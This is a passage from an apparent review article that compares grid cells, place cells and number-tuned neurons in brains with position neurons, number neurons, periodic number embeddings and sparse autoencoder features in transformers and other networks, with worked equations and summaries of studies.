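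Grid-like and place-like units can also appear together without any spatial target. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units to predict its next sensory input from incomplete earlier inputs and its own turns and speed. One network developed 58 grid-like units and 307 place-like ones. Ten repetitions with different seeds each produced about 299 place-like units, but the number of grid-like units varied widely around an average of 30.

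The grid-like units depended heavily on Dale's law, the biological rule that a neuron's outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. When Wang and colleagues removed this constraint, the number of grid-like units driven only by other units fell from 58 to 3. Transformers have no such constraint on the signs of their weights, so similar units may not appear in a language model, even though next-token prediction resembles the training objective used here.

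### Attractors, and why a transformer can do without them

The leading explanation of how real grid cells path integrate is a continuous attractor, a network whose connections can hold a pattern of activity at any position along a line, ring or sheet. If *r*(*x*) is the activity of the neuron at position *x* on the sheet, a standard model is

d*r*(*x*)/d*t* = −*r*(*x*) + *g*[(*W* ∗ *r*)(*x*)]

Here *g* is a nonlinear function and *W* ∗ *r* is the total input from the other neurons, with connection strengths that depend only on distance. Neurons excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further away.

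A faint ripple of frequency *k* in otherwise uniform activity grows at a rate of −1 + *g*′*Ŵ*(*k*), where *g*′ is the slope of the nonlinearity and *Ŵ*(*k*) is the strength of the connections at that frequency. The ripple therefore grows when *g*′*Ŵ*(*k*) is greater than 1. Local excitation with wider inhibition makes *Ŵ* peak at a frequency above zero, just as the dip does in a readout target. The nonlinearity eventually stops the growth and leaves a regular lattice of bumps.

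Distortions of this lattice die away, but the lattice itself can slide freely because the connections are the same everywhere. Neurons that respond to both position and movement can shift it. Pairs of grid cells keep the same relation to each other when the surroundings or the animal's behaviour change, which is one sign of such dynamics in the brain.

A brain needs this kind of mechanism because it must keep representing a position after the input that determined it has gone. The drawback is that the stored position drifts. If noise shifts the pattern by an independent error of typical size *e* at each step, the typical error after *n* steps is *e*√*n*.

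A transformer keeps the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, and its attention heads can read them again at every position, so the model can compute the count at token 50 from the tokens themselves, without using the count at token 49. Updating a count from one token to the next is difficult. An attention head reads the vectors that enter its own layer, so information that moves to a later token can move on again only from a higher layer. A model with *L* layers can chain at most *L* such steps in one pass. A smooth curve in a transformer's activations is therefore not evidence of attractor dynamics.

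*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to recompute a position in this way. A walker took 20 steps on a square lattice and had to finish at a set point. The transformers saw up to eight of its moves and predicted the next one. In a typical model, the first attention head gave almost equal weight to every move so far. It copied opposite vectors for left and right, and likewise for up and down. Its output therefore contained the average move:

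(1/*t*) Σᵢ Δᵢ = **x**ₜ/*t*

where Δᵢ is the *i*th move and **x**ₜ is the position after *t* moves. After right, right, up and left, for example, the average is (¼, ¼). The output also had a component that grew roughly as log *t*.

A linear map from these coordinates (the two averages and log *t*) to the activations after attention explained 86 to 99 percent of the activations' variance. The activations even distinguished positions that had identical probabilities for the next move. Sixty recurrent networks learned to predict the walks equally well, and probes could recover the coordinates from them too, but the coordinates explained only part of their activity.

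The transformers tracked position with roughly one direction per coordinate and didn't need a population of place-like units. However, a walk of eight moves requires little resolution. Averaging also brings neighbouring positions closer together as a sequence grows, since one extra step to the right changes the average by only 1/*t*. A model that must count accurately over long stretches of text would have to offset this shrinkage or use a different weighting.

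### What a transformer needs in order to resemble the hippocampus

Adding recurrence to a transformer can produce grid cells. James Whittington and colleagues did this in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021), which compares transformers with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. That model moves around simulated environments with a shared structure and predicts its next observation. It updates an entorhinal position vector *g* with each movement, and its hippocampal memory links each observation *x* to the position where it occurred.

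In simplified form, the memory is a matrix *M* = Σ *x*_τ *g*_τᵀ, summed over past steps τ. Multiplying it by the current position vector gives

*M gₜ* = Σ_τ (*g*_τ · *gₜ*) *x*_τ

Each past observation is retrieved in proportion to how similar its position is to the current one. This is attention without the step that converts scores into attention weights. The current position is the query, the past positions are the keys, and the past observations are the values, which are the vectors that a head copies.

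| Hippocampal model | Modified transformer |
|---|---|
| Entorhinal position vector | Position encoding |
| Updating that vector with each movement | Recurrent update of the encoding |
| Sensory observation | Value |
| Stored links between positions and observations | Keys and values from earlier steps |
| Recalling an observation from a position | Attention |

An ordinary transformer can mix content and position in its queries, keys and values. To match the hippocampal model, Whittington and colleagues computed queries and keys from the position encodings alone, with the same weights for both, and values from the observations alone. They also replaced the usual encodings with learned recurrent ones:

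*e*ₜ₊₁ = σ(*e*ₜ*W*ₐ)

where *W*ₐ is a matrix specific to the action *a*, and σ is here a nonlinear function. After training, units in these encodings resembled grid cells. Place-like fields appeared in "memory neurons", which each correspond to one stored step and have the attention weight on that step as their activity. Such a neuron becomes active again when the model returns to the place where the memory formed.

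Place-like fields need only attention that matches similar positions, which is possible in any transformer, but the grid-like units came from the recurrent encoding, which current language models lack. For a language model to track a character count the way the modified transformer tracks position, RoPE's rotation would have to depend on the number of characters in each token, rather than being the same for every token.

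### Periodic codes from modular addition

A task that is itself circular can produce periodic codes without any such change to the transformer. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer trained to compute *a* + *b* modulo 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The model fitted its training examples well before it could solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. It had learned to represent each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies ω = 2π*k*/113, and to combine them with the identity

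cos ω(*a* + *b*) = cos ω*a* cos ω*b* − sin ω*a* sin ω*b*

and its counterpart for sines. Each candidate answer *c* then receives a score of cos ω(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) found the same method in a recurrent network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network used six frequencies, *k* = 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the next best, with scores of 1 and 0.998. Adding all six with equal weight gives 6 for the correct answer and about 2.9 for the next best.

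This is a population code. When Rangamani removed any one frequency from the output layer, accuracy stayed above 99 percent. It fell to 87 percent with three removed, 28 percent with four and chance with all six. Unlike extra grid modules, extra frequencies don't extend the range of numbers the code can represent. Because 113 is prime, each frequency already gives all 113 numbers different phases, so adding more only makes the numbers easier to tell apart. A transformer and a recurrent network learned the same method, which suggests that it comes mainly from the task.

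### Periods in ordinary text

The number embeddings of language models have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, even though nothing in ordinary text requires a model to add numbers modulo 10. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026) found that different model families learn equivalent sinusoidal structures that are largely interchangeable. To find the cause, Fu and colleagues trained their own models, mostly with about 300 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each number from 0 to 999 was a single token.

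They trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder on division by *T*, and scored them with

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100 percent. The transformer reached a κ of 85 for remainders modulo 10, which means that the probe identified the last digit about 87 percent of the time. The LSTM, despite its larger peak at period 10, stayed at chance.

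A theorem by Fu and colleagues explains how a peak can exist without a usable code. Sort the *N* numbers into classes by their remainder, and let Φ be the total Fourier power at period *T* and its harmonics (periods *T*/2, *T*/3 and so on). Then

variance between the class averages = Φ/*N*

If Φ is zero, the class averages coincide. Complete separation by a linear probe therefore requires some power, because the average of points on one side of a boundary lies on that side too. The theorem's claim that a probe needs a peak even to beat chance is slightly too strong. For example, if three even numbers have embeddings of −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

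Their proof that a peak is not sufficient uses a one-dimensional embedding. Write a number as *n* = 10*m* + *r*, where *r* is its last digit, and let

*e*(*n*) = *Ar* + *Bm*

With *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.001, numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, well away from the other classes. With *B* = 20, 17 lies at 27, 18 at 28 and 27 at 47. The numbers are in their usual order, so the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals, so it gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right. The peak at period 10 is identical in both cases, because *B* shifts every class average by the same amount.

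The LSTM's embeddings have a similar problem. Their ratio of between-class to within-class variance, measured along the direction that best separates the classes, is about a hundredth of the transformer's.

### Which parts of the data matter

Fu and colleagues then removed certain kinds of structure from the transformer's training data or restricted what it could attend to. The Fourier peaks remained after every change, but the probes failed after at least some of them.

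| Change during training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Number sequences swapped between documents | 29 |
| Every number drawn at random, with the original frequencies | Chance |

Replacing numbers at random destroys every relation between them and their surroundings but preserves how often each one occurs. The peaks must therefore come from those frequencies, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. Frequencies alone are not enough to produce a usable code for the last digit. Swapping numbers between documents did more damage than hiding all other numbers, so a large part of the information comes from the words around a number.

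The architecture matters too, even among recurrent networks. Two newer ones, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 70 and 80, while the LSTM scored near zero. The LSTM was somewhat smaller than the other models, at 232 million parameters, and was trained with AdamW, an optimizer that gave the transformer only 72, but neither difference is likely to explain so low a score. When the researchers added residual connections like those of a transformer, the LSTM reached 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even.

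### When addition does and does not produce a periodic code

Arithmetic provides a second route to the same code. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. Each output token is then

*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1000

so the task contains modular addition. These models developed sharp peaks and almost perfect probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. In a second task, the numbers and their sum all stayed below 1,000 and each fitted in one token, so no sum ever wrapped around. The resulting codes varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. The way that text is split into tokens can therefore determine whether a periodic code appears.

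The number base affects which periods a model learns. After training on six-digit sums in base 15, probes recovered remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 perfectly, but in base 16 the only peaks were arbitrary and probes performed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the bases' factors, since addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 has no such split. Factors can't be the whole explanation, because addition modulo 113 has no such split either, yet networks trained on it readily learn periodic codes.

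Larger language models can encode periods that don't stand out in text. Probes for remainders modulo 7 were at or near chance in seven of the eight pretrained models tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, but reached a κ of 84 in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Remainders modulo 7 and 10 together distinguish 70 numbers, while the last digit alone distinguishes 10. A large model's embeddings may therefore contain some of the information that a combinatorial code would use, although a successful probe doesn't show that the model combines the remainders to identify a number.

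## Recordings: tuning curves of neurons and of sparse autoencoder features

Physiologists can record from only a small sample of an animal's neurons, whereas researchers can record every unit of a transformer on any input. But a model has so many units that researchers need an automatic test to pick out the tuned ones, and the choice of test partly determines which tuning curves they find.

### Early examples

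Curve detectors are neurons in image classifiers that each respond to curved edges in a limited range of orientations, and a family of them covers all orientations. Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's ten character-count features to curve detectors and to place cells, because in all three, each unit is active over a particular range of a continuous quantity. Chris Olah predicted that curve detectors would also have a rippled geometry, and Liv Gorton later observed it in the classifier InceptionV1.

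GPT-2's position code was an early example in language models. GPT-2 learns a vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding. In a few dimensions these vectors trace a helix, and the similarity between two of them oscillates with the distance between their positions. Because the vectors were learned rather than built from sines and cosines, they are better evidence than RoPE that training can discover a periodic code. But a helix in the input vectors doesn't establish that later parts of the model have units tuned to particular positions.

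### Position neurons

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found such units in OPT, a family of transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's MLP neurons use ReLU, so each one is either active or exactly zero. For every neuron, they measured the fraction of texts *f*ₚ in which it was active at each position *p* from 1 to *T* = 2,048. They then calculated the mutual information between activity and position:

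*I* = (1/*T*) Σₚ [*f*ₚ log(*f*ₚ/*f*) + (1 − *f*ₚ) log((1 − *f*ₚ)/(1 − *f*))]

where *f* is the neuron's overall frequency of activation. The result is zero if position makes no difference. A neuron that is active in 30 percent of texts over the first half of the range and 70 percent over the second half scores about 0.08 with natural logarithms, which is enough to pass their threshold of 0.05. The measure does not favour any particular shape of tuning curve.

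In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off according to position alone, whether the text was an encyclopedia article, mathematics or code. Their active ranges were shifted copies of one another that together covered every position, and none of the neurons was redundant. Voita and her co-authors call these neurons oscillatory because each one switches on and off repeatedly as the position increases, which makes them more like the grid cells of one module than like place cells. Other neurons were active only before or after a certain position, or over a wider range, and could resolve the ambiguity that this repetition creates, so the combination is close to a nested code.

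Oscillatory neurons were the most common kind of position neuron in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but larger models had none. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position. When they retrained the smallest model on less data, oscillatory neurons were absent at 50,000 and 150,000 batches but had appeared by 300,000. A version without any position encoding also developed strong position neurons, though no oscillatory ones, so position neurons are not just copies of the position vectors added to the input. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had already reported neurons that track line length in recurrent networks in 2015.

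### Number neurons in 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, searched for number neurons in 17 open models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is *n*" for *n* from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of its MLP neurons at the number. For each model, they selected the neuron whose activation correlated most strongly with *n* on some of the numbers, then measured its correlation on the others. This held-out correlation was between 0.68 and 0.98 in every model.

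Neurons selected for their correlation with magnitude must be tested on numbers that weren't used to select them, because some will correlate by chance. Llama 3.1 8B has about 450,000 MLP neurons. If all of them responded at random to 20 numbers, the best would still have a correlation of about 0.85 with magnitude on those numbers, but no correlation on new ones.

But the lower correlations do not prove that there is a magnitude code. A neuron that only distinguished one-digit from two-digit numbers would have a correlation of 0.72 with *n* over this range. Larger numbers also appear less often in text, so a neuron that responds to common tokens could look like one that responds to small numbers.

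Ranking neurons by linear correlation also hides peaked tuning. Suppose a neuron's activity follows a parabola with its peak at *m*. Over the numbers from 1 to 40, its squared correlation with *n* is

*r*² = (*m* − 20.5)² / [(*m* − 20.5)² + 26.6]

The rest of the variance is what a quadratic curve explains and a straight line does not.

| Peak of the parabola | Correlation with *n* | Extra *R*² from a quadratic fit |
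|---|---|---|
| 20.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 35 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

A neuron tuned perfectly to the middle of the range has no linear correlation, so it comes last in the ranking. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons this way, they found only monotonic ones, whose activity rises or falls steadily. They next selected the 30 neurons in each model that a quadratic curve fitted best on held-out numbers. They classed a neuron as bell-shaped if the quadratic improved *R*² by more than 0.15 and peaked between 5 and 36. All the models had bell-shaped neurons, with hundreds to thousands among the well-tuned ones, but these did not always reach the top 30.

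| Family | Models | Bell-shaped neurons in the top 30 | Correlation between digit and word tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17 to 43% | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17 to 40% | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Phi | 2 | 13 to 27% | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0 and 23% | 0.51 and 0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0 to 10% | 0.01 to 0.64 |

Wu and her co-authors call the quadratic criterion shape-agnostic, but it still favours broad curves. The best quadratic fit has an *R*² of about 0.7 for a neuron that is equally active from 11 to 30 and silent elsewhere, but only 0.17 for one that is active only from 18 to 22, even without noise. Relative to the whole range, the second neuron's curve is about as narrow as that of Haiku's feature for 35 to 55 characters. The audit could therefore have missed a fine tiling of the number range. Even a perfect parabola fails the threshold of 0.15 if its peak is near either end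 of the range, below about 8 or above about 33.

The last column of the table comes from a test of whether the bell-shaped neurons respond to magnitude or to particular digit tokens. Wu and colleagues presented the same numbers as words, such as "seventeen" for 17, and correlated each neuron's tuning curves for digits and words. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron with a peak near 18 had a correlation of 0.96. The bell-shaped neurons averaged 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Mistral and Phi models, while randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.30 to 0.51, depending on the model. The difference was large in Phi and modest in Ministral, the smaller Mistral model. Most of the Qwen models had averages no higher than the range for random neurons, so their few bell-shaped neurons may be detecting tokens.

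Language models therefore contain both number codes physiologists have described in animals. The proportions depend on the model family, much as they seem to depend on the brain region and perhaps the species. But the evidence is weaker than Nieder's in monkeys, because his experiments varied the size, density and arrangement of the dots, whereas changing "17" to "seventeen" only replaces one symbol for the number with another. Wu and colleagues suggest using stimuli without number symbols, which in text might mean a list of items to count.

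They also derive that a monotonic code is best for a model that represents number by a single coordinate with fixed noise. This result applies to the coordinate, not to the units that produce it, so it is consistent with neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves. In Ganguli and Simoncelli's efficient population code, for instance, every unit has a peaked tuning curve.

### Looking for place cells in a grid world

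In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) searched Llama 3.1 8B for units that respond to location. The model had to guide an agent to a goal on a five-by-five grid. Prompts gave the same information in six formats: JSON coordinates, chess notation, grids of symbols or words, and prose descriptions by row or by column. For each format, Martorell tested whether each unit's activation predicted that the agent was in a particular cell, and found hundreds to thousands of such units per layer.

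Martorell cautions that these units may be detecting patterns in the text rather than locations. In a JSON prompt, for example, an agent in one cell always produces the same pair of digits at the same point in the text, so a unit that detects those digits looks like a place cell. A unit with an abstract place field should respond to the same cell in every format, and no unit did. Martorell concludes that the model does not recognise specific locations the way brains do.

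Some units did correlate with simpler properties in all six formats: 448 with the agent's horizontal coordinate, 258 with its vertical coordinate, and 373 with its presence in a border square. These counts were far higher than when Martorell shuffled the units between formats. The border units are only loosely comparable to boundary cells, because 16 of the 25 squares are on the border and the test did not distinguish between walls.

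Finding no place cells suggests that there are none but doesn't establish it. A unit had to pass a strict significance test in all six formats, and the agent occupies any one position in only a small share of trials, so the test for a single position has less power than the test for a coordinate. The linear test for coordinates, like a linear ranking of number neurons, can also miss units that respond most to the middle of the range. For example, a unit that is most active in the middle column, and equally active on either side, has no correlation with the horizontal coordinate.

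The interpretation also depends on what the units are. Martorell reports that 59.7 percent of the units correlated with whether the model's moves were correct in the JSON format, and puts the number of correlated units in the tens of thousands. That fits the 131,072 coordinates of the residual stream (4,096 in each of 32 layers) much better than the roughly 450,000 MLP neurons. If the units are residual stream coordinates, the rotation argument applies, and it means little whether one coordinate has a bump. Silencing the position units shared by all six formats also did not reduce performance. The model reached the goal in 62 percent of trials, compared with 59 percent when intact.

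A map may also be unnecessary. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models short statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about relationships that followed from them. Some tasks involved orderings, such as by age, which a model could represent by placing people along a line. The researchers recombined activations from different prompts and found that the models mainly stored separate links between pairs and combined them when a question required it. With only three names per prompt, though, a common scale would have offered little advantage.

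### Why a sparse dictionary tiles a curve

Tuned MLP neurons are parts of the model, but sparse autoencoder features are not, and an autoencoder can produce a row of overlapping tuning curves from a curve that has no units at all. Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and that the autoencoder minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *a*ᵢ

where *x̂* is its reconstruction, *a*ᵢ are the feature activations and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. If *n* features point in evenly spaced directions, every point on the circle lies between two of them, and those two can reconstruct it exactly. Averaged around the circle, their activations add up to

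(*n*/π) tan(π/*n*)

The penalty is 1.27 for 4 features, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, so extra features reduce it even when the reconstruction is already perfect. Each of the 24 features is active over only 30 degrees, and its activation rises and falls smoothly, as in a population code.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on such a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. The loss kept falling slightly as the features divided the circle more finely, and levelled off only once there were dozens of features.

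The same argument applies to any smooth curve, because a short enough stretch is almost straight and two neighbouring features can reconstruct it. Halving the distance between features reduces the remaining gap to about a quarter. The advantage of tiling should be greater for a curve that ripples. One example is the five-dimensional curve made from a constant and two equally strong frequencies. A dictionary with one feature for the constant and a pair of opposite features for each wave coordinate needs activations that add up to 2.06 on average. A fine tiling brings this sum close to 1, with only two features active at a time.

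Michaud and colleagues also found a case in which tiling stops early. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, probably one in each direction along each axis. A likely reason is that the encoder activates a feature only when a weighted sum exceeds a fixed threshold, so the feature cannot cover the same narrow range of angles at every radius. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a feature is active within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument against runaway tiling, because features in real models vary in intensity.

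### Finer tiles or rarer features

Runaway tiling would waste much of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues describe training as a problem of allocation. Let *p*ᵢ be how often feature or manifold *i* occurs in the activations, and suppose that giving it *n*ᵢ dictionary entries leaves a loss of *n*ᵢ^(−β). At the optimum, one more entry must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes, so

*n*ᵢ ∝ *p*ᵢ^(1/(1+β))

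Suppose the *i*th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size, *N*. If α is larger, it grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up most of a dictionary with 100 million entries, which found only 3 million features.

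Michaud and colleagues do not determine whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows the true exponents. Firing frequencies in autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 fall with slopes of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their own formula equals 1 + α, so these measurements would make α negative, which is outside the range the theory covers.

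They also looked for near-duplicate directions, which a very fine tiling would produce. In some dictionaries for a Gemma 2 model, only 10 to 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined more closely, those neighbours were never active. This is good evidence against extremely fine tiling, but little evidence about coarser tilings. Adjacent features on a circle are that similar only when there are at least 26 of them, so this search could easily miss a tiling like Haiku's ten features.

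### Capture, shattering and dilution in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curve or surface. In subspace capture, a small group of features spans the dimensions the curve occupies, and the same group is active everywhere on it. In shattering, features divide the curve into regions with little overlap. In dilution, several redundant features are active at each point, and the set of active features changes gradually along the curve. The paper uses "tiling" for both shattering and dilution.

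| | Number of features | Active at each point | Pairs of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace capture | About one per dimension | The whole group | Active together |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few | Mostly exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many more | Several, with much redundancy | Mixed |

Their experiments on artificial data show how much this depends on the autoencoder. They built activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained autoencoders that differed only in how many features could be active at once, from 3 to 25. With very few active features, the autoencoders shattered the shapes. With an intermediate number they came closest to capture, and with more they produced dilution. All the autoencoders were trained on the same shapes, so a row of localized features is not by itself evidence of localized units in the data.

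Bhalla and her co-authors trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with most dictionaries containing 32,768 or 65,536 features. They examined the model's representations of colours, temperatures, ages, days, years and other continuous concepts. The share of variance that the dictionary explained kept rising well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. However, capture is a demanding standard because feature activations cannot be negative, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three features even though it occupies only two dimensions.

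In most dictionaries, some of the features for years were active every ten years, on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. This resembles a code with separate units for the tens digit and the last digit, and the ten-year pattern is periodic like a grid cell's firing. But tokenization offers a simpler explanation. Llama 3 splits 1984 into the tokens "198" and "4", and Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, so a feature for years ending in 4 may be detecting the token "4", a textual motif like those in the grid world.

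When many features share one curve, a researcher has to work out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons. They set *s*ᵢ to +1 if feature *i* is active on a token and −1 if it is not, and fit

*P*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs. Each *h*ᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall, and *J*ᵢⱼ, the coupling, measures the direct relation between two features once the model has accounted for the others. With only two features,

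*J* = ¼ ln[*P*(both) *P*(neither) / (*P*(only *i*) *P*(only *j*))]

Suppose two features are each active on 10 percent of tokens. Their coupling *J* is zero if they are active together on 1 percent of tokens, as expected by chance. It is 0.71 if they are active together on 5 percent and −0.63 if they are active together on 0.1 percent. Capture should therefore produce positive couplings, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. An algorithm then looks for groups of features with strong couplings of either sign.

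In Llama, couplings clearly separated the features for colours, days and temperatures, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is. The similarity of the features' directions, which researchers had used for this purpose before, did not separate them clearly. This is not surprising, because features for distant parts of a curve can point in unrelated directions. The comparison covered only three features for each of the three concepts. When applied to a whole dictionary, the coupling method recovered some known groups and found a new one related to measurement error in scientific writing.

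Exclusion is hard to detect for rare features. If two independent features are each active on one token in a thousand, both are active on one token in a million, so it takes many millions of tokens to tell exclusion from chance. Bhalla and colleagues warn that features that respond to several concepts make the groups unreliable.

Different autoencoders divided the same curves differently. Across the whole dictionary, feature directions matched poorly from one autoencoder to another, but the autoencoders agreed strongly when activations were compared only at points on a particular curve. The curve seems to be a property of the model, while its division into features depends largely on the autoencoder.

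### Separating the model's code from the tool's

Haiku's character-count features are the main counterevidence, because their receptive fields stayed very similar in dictionaries of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the features, since no count can be below zero. Some features did split, but the resulting versions covered the same range of counts. One version was active at all line widths, another mainly on long lines, and a third mainly near the end of the line.

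These results rule out runaway tiling for the character count, at least over the dictionary sizes tested. They do not establish that Haiku itself divides the count into ten ranges, because a method that always favors a certain width would also give the same answer at every size. The early plateau that Michaud and colleagues observed shows that a dictionary can stop adding features to a manifold for reasons unrelated to how the model divides it. At two features per dimension, a six-dimensional curve would get about 12 features, close to the ten found for Haiku. But features along the axes of a rippling curve would switch on and off several times as the count increased, whereas each of Haiku's features covers a single range.

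Varying the dictionary's sparsity would be more informative than varying its size, since sparsity determined the type of code in the artificial data. If Haiku's receptive fields widened or narrowed with sparsity, their width would be a property of the dictionary. Researchers could also generate artificial activations that follow Haiku's average curve with similar scatter but have no underlying units, then train the same kind of dictionary on them. If this dictionary produced the same ten receptive fields, the features would provide no evidence of a population code beyond the curve itself.

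The most direct evidence comes from the model's own neurons. OPT's ten position neurons are a strong case because no dictionary was involved, each neuron applies its own threshold, and together they cover every position. The bell-shaped number neurons are also part of their models, but counting them does not establish that they tile the number range, which would require peaks spread across the range with enough overlap to leave no gaps.

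Silencing neurons tuned to one range would test whether the model uses them as separate units. If it does, its errors should increase mainly for values in that range. Silencing only one neuron might have no effect even if the model uses it, because neighbours with overlapping receptive fields may compensate. Manipulating a single dictionary feature is harder to interpret, because it tends to push the activations off the curve into states the model doesn't normally produce.

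## Measuring distances and behaviour: is number coded logarithmically, linearly or by digit?

A model could represent the size of numbers in at least three ways, and each implies different distances between activations. With linear spacing, 100 is as far from 200 as 800 is from 900. With logarithmic spacing, 100 is as far from 200 as 10 is from 20, because both pairs have a ratio of 2. If the model encodes each digit separately, 100 is closer to 200 than 199 is, because 100 differs from 200 in one digit and 199 differs in all three. Researchers have reported all three arrangements for a single model, Mistral 7B.

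### Probes for the value of a number

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave addition problems to LLaMA-2 and Mistral models and trained linear probes to read the numbers from the activations. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better. The probes predicted log₂ *x* rather than *x*, because the numbers ranged from two to ten digits and a regression on the raw values could have given erroneous results. "Linearly" in the title therefore describes how a probe reads the value, not how the model spaces the numbers. If anything, the result supports a logarithmic code, although some later papers cite it as evidence for even spacing.

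The high correlations are also less informative than they look, because the dataset contained equally many numbers of each length, so nearly all the variation in log₂ *x* was between lengths. A probe given only the number of digits would have an R² of about 0.99. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions formed horizontal bands, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the length of the numbers. Deeper layers contained finer information, but the probes came within 1 percent of the true value less than half the time at every layer.

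AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, used principal component analysis, which has no target value to fit. They took numbers close to powers of ten, projected the activations onto the first principal component, and averaged the projections for each power. They then fitted the steps between successive averages with

step *i* ≈ αβ^*i*

The spacing is logarithmic if β is 1, because each power of ten then adds the same distance, and linear if β is 10. Across six models, β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33. Partial least squares, a supervised method that finds the direction that varies most closely with the numbers, gave a higher β in every model, from 1.15 to 14.87, so the choice of projection strongly affects the answer.

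AlQuabeh and colleagues reasonably argue that the unsupervised result better reflects the model's own geometry. But the first component accounted for only 31 to 60 percent of the variance, and powers of ten cannot separate magnitude from length, because a model that represented only the number of digits would also have a β of 1. In a control experiment, the first component still ordered random strings of letters well in two of the models, with rank correlations of 0.89.

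A logarithmic code can also pass a test for linear coding if the range of numbers is short. Suppose a number's position along some direction is exactly ln *x*, and a linear probe predicts *x* from this position. The table gives the probe's best possible performance on all whole numbers in each of three ranges.

| Range | R² of the linear probe | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | 0.99 | 13 |
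| 100 to 1,000 | 0.93 | 70 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.76 | 140 |

The numbers in the first range differ by at most a factor of 2. The logarithm is almost linear over that range, so an R² of 0.99 would not rule out logarithmic spacing.

### Separate codes for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) noticed that models' wrong answers to arithmetic problems are often far from the correct value but differ from it in only one digit. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in a single digit, and it was wrong 6 percent of the time when the units differed, 3 percent when the tens differed and 8 percent when the hundreds differed. If it compared overall magnitudes, the pairs with different hundreds digits should have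 been the easiest, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

They then trained a probe for each digit *t* to map the activations to a point on a circle:

(cos 2π*t*/10, sin 2π*t*/10)

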